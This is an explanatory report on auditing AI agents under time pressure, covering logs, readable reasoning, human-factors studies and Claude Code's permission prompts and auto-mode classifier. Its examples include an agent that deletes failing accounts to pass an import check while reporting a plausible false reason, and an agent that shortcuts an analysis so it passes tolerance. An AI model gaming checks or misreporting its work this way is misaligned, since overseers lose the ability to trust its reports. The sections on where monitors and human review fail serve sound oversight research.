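# Auditing AI agents under time pressure: logs, readable reasoning and the limits of human review

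## What it means to audit an agent against the clock

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that also powers chatbots. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent can delete files, send messages, pay bills and change databases, and the damage may be complete before anyone reads about it. Auditing an agent means working out from evidence what it did, whether that broke a rule and who was responsible. Some people have weeks to do this, while others have to judge an agent's conduct in seconds, from text that appears faster than they can read.

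### Calls, traces and records

Suppose an office manager at a small company asks an agent to merge duplicate records in the customer database and remove inactive accounts. The agent's language model can act on the database only by writing *tool calls*, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its inputs. One call might search for customers who share an email address. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model processes that text and writes its next call, repeating the cycle until it writes a closing message.

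While this goes on, the manager sees lines such as "Found 212 duplicates" and "Merging entries" in a side panel. The panel is the *trace*, the account of the agent's steps that a person sees. The company's server may also hold a *record*, a stored log of what the agent received, did and caused, which someone can check later. The manager is the *overseer*, the person who answers for the job and can stop it.

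Traces and records can both omit almost everything that matters. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. The paper distinguishes three ideas that people tend to confuse. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, because the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of using that evidence. The paper divides auditability into five conditions, from recoverable actions to protection against tampering.

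Observability, monitoring and explanation each cover less than auditing. Observability lets an engineer see the state of a running system, such as which calls are open and which have failed. Monitoring means watching that state for trouble, perhaps with an alarm that goes off at a hundred deletions a minute. An explanation is an account of why the agent did something. If nobody designed the log to include approvals, the company could have all three and still be unable to tell whether the manager agreed to the deletions. Nian and colleagues point out that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

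Their definition treats the delay between a violation and its discovery as a measure of how good an audit is, not as a requirement for having one. A system can therefore count as auditable even if the answer comes long after the harm. That may suit a court or an insurer, but it does little for the manager at the side panel, who needs the answer quickly.

### A clear account can be false

Suppose the manager also wants the database to pass an import check before the company moves to new software. Forty accounts fail the check because their postcodes are malformed. The agent deletes all forty, the check passes, and a new line appears in the panel: "Removed 40 accounts with no orders since 2021." The agent chose those accounts because they failed the check, and it left three hundred other idle accounts in the table. But the line is plausible and may be true of all forty, in which case a spot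 check would confirm it.

*Legibility* is how easily a person can correctly follow a text in the time available. *Faithfulness* is how far a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its behaviour. The line about the forty accounts is highly legible but unfaithful, and a manager who sees only the panel cannot tell that it is unfaithful.

The same split appears in research on the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Reasoning in a language other than the user's can score zero on legibility and full marks on coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines *monitorability*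 as how well a reader, human or machine, can predict or detect a model's conduct from its reasoning and actions, and argues that evidence of either property does not establish the other. For example, the agent's account of the forty deletions would still be useful to a watchful reader if it mentioned the import check in passing.

### Before, during and after

People can check an agent before it acts, while it runs and after it finishes. Before an action, the agent can stop and ask for approval. The user usually answers, though an organisation may appoint a reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms share a common logic in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. During the run, the user can watch the trace,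 or a security team can watch many agents at once with software that raises alarms. Afterwards, an internal auditor, an outside investigator or a regulator can reconstruct events from the record, often without having used the agent.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, followed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine analyses. The study divides the work a little differently, using "steering" for the limits and guidance that a user sets before the agent starts and placing approval requests under real-time monitoring.

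One of their cases shows why reconstruction matters even when the result looks right. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method averages each fly's speed and then averages across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so the numbers fell within tolerance and the run passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps.

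Passi and Singh's main argument is that the common practice of putting a "human in the loop", where a person approves, corrects or decides, does little by itself to ensure oversight. Overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time, and timely intervention depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the system, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. The person can then intervene without being able to tell when to do so. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for failures that others shaped, a position Passi and Singh describe with the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone". They want builders to make agents inspectable, and the organisations that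 deploy agents to give overseers time, training, access to logs and the authority to halt a run.

The argument is persuasive on reconstruction, where the fieldwork is strong. It is less well supported on live watching, because the laboratory team ran its agents under preset conditions and examined the results later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight needs. Passi is an author of both works, so they are not independent sources.

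### The time budget

Whether a check comes in time is a matter of addition. Call the time between the first sign of a harmful action and the point at which nobody can prevent or undo its harm the *time budget*. Oversight prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time budget.

This is bookkeeping, not an empirical law, but it shows where the seconds go. Say the agent queues up the deletion of 3,000 accounts, and the database makes the whole batch permanent 30 seconds after the first line appears in the panel. There is no backup. The manager looks up after 10 seconds, takes 15 to realise that the list includes paying customers, 5 to decide and 3 to find the stop button. That makes 33 seconds, and the accounts are gone. A bigger stop button would save a second or two. A panel that showed the last order date beside each account might save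 ten. (Where each deletion takes effect at once, the harm mounts gradually and a late stop still rescues what is left.)

Requiring approval in advance removes the deadline. If the agent must ask before it deletes anything, no harm can begin until the manager answers, so the manager can take an hour to review the list. But the agent has to wait for the answer, and it may wait an hour for a twenty-second decision because the manager is at lunch.

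Being able to undo an agent's actions gives people more time to catch a mistake. If the company keeps a backup for seven days, people have a week instead of 30 seconds to notice the lost accounts and restore them. But if the agent has also emailed customers to say their accounts are closed, the backup can't recall those emails. Restoring last Monday's copy on Friday can also wipe out the orders placed in between, so the company can lose more by undoing the mistake the longer people take to notice it.

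The sum is also valid only if the overseer notices the problem. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring found that people follow an automated system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. There is evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

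In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. Its code sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks participants could run. Participants had been warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

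Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether participants caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the figures do not prove that slower readers catch more. They do suggest that finding a well-hidden fault takes minutes, and these participants could choose when to move on. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed a different group, and one AI user in it said of working to a deadline, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless".

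### What a person can read in time

Understanding a text takes at least as long as reading it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The experiment on hurried operators discussed in the next section used time windows of 12 and 25 seconds. At that reading rate, an operator could read about 48 words in the shorter window and 99 in the longer one, but would then have no time left to decide.

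Models write much faster than people read. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first for intelligence among the commercial and open models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at the end of October 2026, had an output speed of 83 tokens a second. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore writes about 62 words a second, nearly 16 times the reading rate. The table applies the same conversion to two faster models on the leaderboard, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest effort setting and Celeris-1, the fastest listed.

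| | In 12 seconds | In 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Person reading at 238 words a minute | 48 words | 99 words |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 83 tokens a second | about 750 words | about 1,560 words |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 234 tokens a second | about 2,100 words | about 4,400 words |
| Celeris-1, 1,663 tokens a second | about 15,000 words | about 31,200 words |

The comparison is rough in both directions. Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, and products often hide some of the model's reasoning, so the overseer does not have to read all of this text. But Brysbaert's figure is for prose. He found that people read non-fiction more slowly than fiction because its words are longer, and a command full of file paths probably takes even longer to read. One person may also have several agents to watch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents outpace human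 review "oversight saturation", and warns that it can occur well before any visible failure.

The length of agent logs is a problem even without a deadline. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. At 238 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read the log and check an answer consisting of two city names.

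Choosing better evidence helps more than reading faster. In the fly laboratory, the lead researcher checked one analysis with a simple plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's front legs alternate, so the two lines should too. Anyone who knows flies can see almost at a glance whether they do, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. But the lines still look fine if the agent mixes up two numbering conventions and shifts every label by one video frame.

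### What the checking costs

This transparency takes up mostly human time and adds little computing time. Nian and colleagues put a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that tests every call against a policy and writes a tamper-evident record, in which later changes can be detected. The checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 in 100 calls, while the model itself typically needs between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The researchers acknowledge that these figures come from their own software, and nobody outside the group had replicated them at the time of publication. Even if the true delay were ten times longer, it would rarely be the main reason an agent is slow.

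Waiting for a person delays the agent far more, and each request also draws on the reviewer's attention, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats as a budget. The paper imagines two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The first reviewer can read every request carefully. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second is clicking approve out of habit and approves a malicious action. This is a thought experiment, not a measurement, but it implies that an extra question can make an overseer worse at answering the rest. Someone also has to spend that half hour reading the log, whether or not the agent sits idle meanwhile.

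The remaining drawback is lost capability, which is the hardest to quantify. An agent limited to methods a person can inspect can't use others that might work better. The fly researcher liked a plain speed cutoff for deciding whether a leg was on the ground or in the air, because he could see the cutoff as a dotted line on the graph. A trained classifier could have used posture, neighbouring frames and several points on the body. He accepted that such a classifier could also be valid, but he would then have needed another way to check whether the agent had applied it to the right signal and the right frames.

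## Experiments on operators with seconds to decide

A better panel might have saved the office manager ten seconds while the agent was deleting accounts. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested this idea in the laboratory. They give volunteers a decision aid that is sometimes wrong, vary how much of its reasoning they show, and limit the time to answer. These aids are much simpler than AI agents, but every decision has a known right answer, so the researchers can count how often people catch a mistake.

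### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants choose uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, for a series of missions. An automated aid recommended a vehicle for each mission, and participants had 25 seconds to accept or reject the advice under low time pressure and 12 under high. The researchers also varied *transparency*, or how much of the aid's reasoning appeared on the screen.

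The same group has used this task, or one very like it, in several studies. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes it in detail. A map shows two vehicles and their routes to a search area. Each vehicle has separate scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Map symbols mark conditions, such as rain, that raise or lower a score, but only if they lie on the vehicle's route. The aid combines all this and labels one vehicle Plan A. The participant either takes Plan A or switches to Plan B.

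With low transparency, the screen shows only how much weight the aid gives each score. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle came out better on each score and three bar graphs of the adjusted figures. The graphs show, above each bar, which conditions the aid included and how much it added or subtracted. If the aid has missed some rain, the graph has no rain symbol there, and anyone can find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

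Participants used the aid's advice less accurately when they had only 12 seconds, and they found the work more demanding. High transparency made them more accurate, and they trusted the aid more and found it easier to use, but it did not reduce the harmful effects of the shorter deadline. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information.

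This may be because a graph helps people find an error only if they have time to compare it with something. Two vehicles with three scores each make six bars to check against the map. A participant who checks them all can spend about four seconds on each bar in a 25-second trial and two in a 12-second trial, with no time left to weigh the results. Some missions need less checking. If fuel carries 80 per cent of the weight, for example, one comparison is enough.

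### Why accuracy can rise without more errors being caught

"Accuracy" in these studies combines two abilities, and an overseer should care more about one of them. The first is accepting advice that is correct. The second is rejecting advice that is wrong, which corresponds to the *catch rate*, the share of errors that a reviewer identifies. Researchers often combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

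d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correct recommendations the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

Suppose an aid gives 75 correct and 25 wrong recommendations. An operator accepts 66 of the correct ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, which makes 81 right decisions and a d′ of about 1.43. With a more transparent screen, the operator accepts 69 of the correct ones and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. The number of right decisions rises to 84 and d′ to about 1.66, but the operator accepts ten wrong recommendations in both cases.

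Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right three times in four. High transparency led students to accept more correct advice, raised d′ (how well they told correct advice from incorrect), sped up correct decisions and lowered reported workload. It made no detectable difference to how often they caught incorrect advice. According to the same paper, Tatasciore and Loft's earlier time-pressure experiment also found a tendency to agree with the aid, and most of its gain came from accepting correct advice.

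The 2024 study also tested whether displaying the aid's confidence helps. About half the students saw each recommendation labelled either "highly" confident, which their training defined as 90 per cent, or "somewhat" confident, defined as 60 per cent. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they caught more errors, but they also rejected more good advice, took longer and found the work harder. When it was highly confident, the reverse happened. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so students with the labels did no better overall than students without them.

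Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested whether people would read extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. In one block of missions, participants could choose to see the detailed display. They chose it on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it added no waiting time. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never opened it. Participants in the first experiment tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, but a larger financial penalty for mistakes made no difference. Participants were no more accurate with the choice than with the display fixed at low or high detail.

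The 2025 paper pools six of the group's experiments, including the one on time pressure. High transparency improved d′ because participants accepted correct advice more often, but the catch rate did not reliably improve. Someone who made an approval screen more transparent in this way could report faster decisions, happier users and a better overall score, while just as many bad actions got through.

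### Showing the advice first or second

Designers can also change when people see the advice. In *AI-before*, the recommendation appears with the problem. In *AI-after*, the person answers alone, then sees the recommendation and may change the answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens.

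Choosing the best medicine scored 1 point, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, each time with a short reason. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. One timer counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. Participants could take longer, but the digits turned red. The table gives the averages without and then with the timers. "Bad advice followed" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted.

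| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | none given |
| AI-before | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Without timers, seeing the AI's advice first or later made no significant difference to score, speed or reliance on bad advice. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but followed significantly more bad advice. Their scores stayed close to those of people who saw the advice later, partly because following the AI also saves time when it is right.

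Swaroop and colleagues explain the extra reliance by *anchoring*, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Adjusting away from the anchor takes mental effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner, so their final answer stays closer to where they started. If they started from the AI's answer, they have less time to test it and find a flaw. People who have already worked out their own answer start from that instead. Earlier work by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues discuss, fits this account. When people had already made a first judgement, giving them less time to revise it usually made them rely on the AI less.

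The better order depends on how serious a mistake would be. At the average speeds in the table, a person who sees the advice first completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points, but adopts about seven bad recommendations. A person who sees the advice second completes about 22 puzzles in the same time, earns about 17 points and adopts about four bad recommendations. A team sorting routine messages might prefer to show the advice first, but showing it second looks better for commands that nobody can undo.

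The effect of the order may also depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis of hurried participants who saw both orders, those who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when it came second. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came first.

An earlier experiment by the same group, with 159 people, gives weaker support. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They relied more on early advice in the timed blocks, but the difference was not significant. People who had worked with a timer tended to keep hurrying in later blocks without one, which may have hidden a difference between the blocks. Swaroop and colleagues therefore used separate groups in the main experiment.

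Asking people for their own judgement first does not fully protect them from the effects of hurry. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered each one alone, then saw the AI's verdict and gave a final answer. The researchers chose 24 reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Each correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. Under time pressure, participants earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds, and under payment pressure they also lost 80 cents for each mistake.

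Some participants saw only the classifier's verdict, some saw the words that had influenced it, and some read an explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had produced reasons for whichever verdict it was given, so its text did not reflect how the classifier had reached that verdict. Participants who read these explanations were the most accurate overall, but time pressure clearly hurt their performance. It made them less likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a correct one when the AI was wrong. The threat of losing money had mixed effects and did not reliably make people more careful.

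With a 30-second limit per review, people in this study took about 20 seconds. Without the limit, they averaged about 30. The on-screen clock therefore made them use less time than they had. A countdown beside an approval button could also rush an overseer, even if the deadline is generous.

### Ships and nuclear control rooms

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. An aid called Caskade recommended a direction, and the students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn. They had learned that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other vessel, but Caskade sometimes correctly recommended turning left.

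In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students beforehand that Caskade took this rule into account. The students followed 61 per cent of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study that used a version without the rule. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68 per cent compared with 85. This looks promising because people read the explanation before the clock started, but the researchers had changed both the aid and the instructions, and they compared groups from separate studies. The students followed 72 per cent of correct turn recommendations and 68 per cent of wrong advice, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. The paper contradicts itself on safety, first crediting the change with safer steering and later reporting no improvement.

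The second experiment gave half of 56 students a confidence figure with each recommendation. The figure had no detectable effect on how often they followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that transparency is not a "one-size-fits-all solution".

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what individual automatic components, such as controllers and safety interlocks, were doing. In the third, the automation carried out operating procedures itself, and separate "agent displays" showed its activity. The researchers did not find the same benefit in that study.

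The third study is the closest to overseeing an AI agent, because the crews watched a system act instead of choosing between two recommendations. It gives some reason to doubt that a display that works for one component will also work for a system that carries out a whole procedure. It does not show that transparency is useless for such systems, and the studies did not set out to test different deadlines. The difference may arise because an operator can check a component's state at a glance, while judging a procedure also requires knowing which steps have already happened and whether the next one makes sense.

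### Where the findings conflict

The studies disagree most about transparency's effect on the catch rate. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier vehicle study in which transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones. The pooled experiments found only the first benefit. A 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite, found that transparency lowered the catch rate.

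One explanation is that people treat a display of reasons as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants in a similar vehicle task could check the advice with a calculator for a small penalty. With more transparency they checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. They were more likely to check, and to reject wrong advice, when the stakes were high. In the 2025 experiment on choosing a display, however, higher stakes did not improve accuracy.

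Practice may matter too. The detailed display did not significantly improve d′ overall in either of the 2025 experiments. But in the last block of the second experiment, participants using the detailed display did better than those using the simple one, a gap that was absent in the first block. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people need consistent practice before they can use the extra information well. If so, a detailed approval screen may be least useful to someone who rarely sees it.

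The two tests of stated confidence also had different results. Students in the vehicle task changed their behaviour when the confidence label changed, but students on the simulated ship did not. The labels in the vehicle task stood for 90 and 60 per cent. Caskade's stated confidence ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, although it was always right on the easiest problems and wrong on 41 per cent of the hardest. This narrow range gave students little reason to treat some recommendations differently from others.

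### From a recommendation to an agent's trace

Apart from the automated reactor procedures, these aids gave one short piece of advice at a time. Participants had training, and in the vehicle task they learned after every mission whether they had been right. Errors were common, ranging from about one recommendation in eight in the first ship experiment to half of the hotel verdicts. An overseer of an AI agent may go through many harmless actions before a harmful one, and may never learn about the mistakes that got through. (The section on permission prompts looks at how vigilance falls over a session.)

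The vehicle display was also accurate, so if the aid ignored the rain, the graph showed it. An agent's trace can leave out the import check that determined which accounts the agent deleted, and then even a reader with plenty of time can't review that step. The trace may also be long. If people struggle to check six bars in 12 seconds, they are unlikely to do better with several pages of commands and explanations in the same time. It seems reasonable to expect that time pressure will also harm reviews of agents, and that transparency is less certain to help.

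These experiments may underestimate experts with a well-designed screen, because most of the volunteers were students or online workers new to the task. In the vehicle task, people also had to calculate which of two usable options was better. An overseer often has an easier question to answer, such as whether the agent is about to change a database without permission. Someone who knows that database could recognise the problem from a single line. Researchers have also begun to test people on real agent traces, which a later section covers.

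The results on order suggest that designers could test software that first asks the manager which kinds of account to delete, and only then shows the agent's list of 3,000 accounts and its reasons for deleting them. The manager would compare the list with their own answer. This would take time, as it did with the alien puzzles, and would work only if the manager knew enough to answer. The manager could also write down which kinds of account to delete before the agent starts, when there is no deadline.

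## Permission prompts in Claude Code

The volunteers in those experiments had to answer within a time limit. A *permission prompt*, which asks a person to approve one action before an agent takes it, has no deadline because the agent waits for an answer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used these prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic's published figures on how people answer them suggest that removing the deadline does not by itself make people careful.

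### What the user sees

Claude Code runs in a developer's terminal or code editor. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, in Manual mode the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. It can read files in the project without asking. The prompt shows the command, and the user approves or refuses it. For a shell command, the user can also tell Claude Code not to ask again, or approve it and hand later decisions to an automated reviewer.

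A user who sees a command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever setup.py contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In another 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

*Aegis OS* (2026) replays 50 scripted coding sessions and counts 860 prompts if every change needs approval. Assuming each prompt takes five seconds, the waiting totals about 72 minutes, or 86 seconds per session. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words at normal speed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer says prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

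Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the permission prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

### Prompts approved, plans rejected

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. Claude Code can also write a plan and ask for approval before it edits anything, and users rejected 39 per cent of those plans, 13 times the rejection rate for prompts.

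A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an approval rate can reflect how reviewers behave as their queue grows, and recommends measuring separately whether the outcomes were correct. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent between March and August is also hard to interpret, because the agent, its users and the mix of prompts may all have changed.

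Anthropic takes the contrast with plans as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan explains what the agent intends before the work starts, while a prompt interrupts the work to show one command. Someone who is careful about one thing can still be careless about another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers it was 67 per cent, not a significant difference.

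People may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one. The button for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes, so someone who likes the plan but wants a different software library would presumably press it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65 per cent said it had misunderstood the task and 54 per cent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

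A permission prompt is a poor place to raise that kind of disagreement. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. After one developer they interviewed refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether it was still staying within his limits.

Both explanations probably contribute to the 39 per cent, but neither makes it a measure of how often people catch dangerous steps in plans. Finding that out would require putting a dangerous step into some plans and counting the objections. Anthropic's August post reports a test of this kind for prompts, but not for plans.

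### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

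The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. *Auto mode*, in which software instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
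|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the person and the software together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the software alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

The person also adds less than the 13.6 per cent figure suggests. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only 6. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

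This calculation applies to people who review as these testers did. Someone who caught half of the software's misses would bring the combined rate to about 94.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way when they know software has already checked the command, which automation bias gives some reason to doubt.

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the software's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the fall, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example in how fast they clicked through prompts.

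Fatigue explains less of the overall result than the fall suggests, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have been used to clicking "approve" in their own work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to protect a test environment, and a rest break would not help with any of these.

Developers describe similar habits in surveys. Of the 107 practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and developers may be less careful than they say.

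Knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

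### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a developer can click "approve" in 2 seconds or read the prompt properly in 20. Reading all 1,000 takes an extra five hours and catches at most one problem. For the other 999, approving without reading is faster and leads to the same result, so developers have little day-to-day incentive to read carefully.

Reading can still be worth the time. If the dangerous command would destroy 100 hours of work and a careful reader would catch it half the time, reading saves an average of

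1/1,000 × 1/2 × 100 hours = 3 minutes per prompt

at a cost of 18 seconds. But nobody experiences that average. The developer loses 18 seconds again and again, and may wait months for the one occasion that repays them. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever serious mistakes are rare. The study had one dangerous command per session, and in everyday work they are presumably rarer still.

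In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately blocked about 60 per cent of the seven, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test. Problems were rarer in Anthropic's test, which may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different people, tasks and kinds of wrong action.

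Yan also tested a version of the idea that the office manager could set rules before the agent starts. Some participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting something. They saw fewer prompts, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent was already working, and then they often said yes.

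### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default on 14 August. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's March account and current documentation together give this sequence for each action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
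2. It lets through read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Developers can check those edits later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a *classifier*, a second AI model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
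5. If it still objects, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask. The action then stays blocked and Claude continues with the rest of its work.

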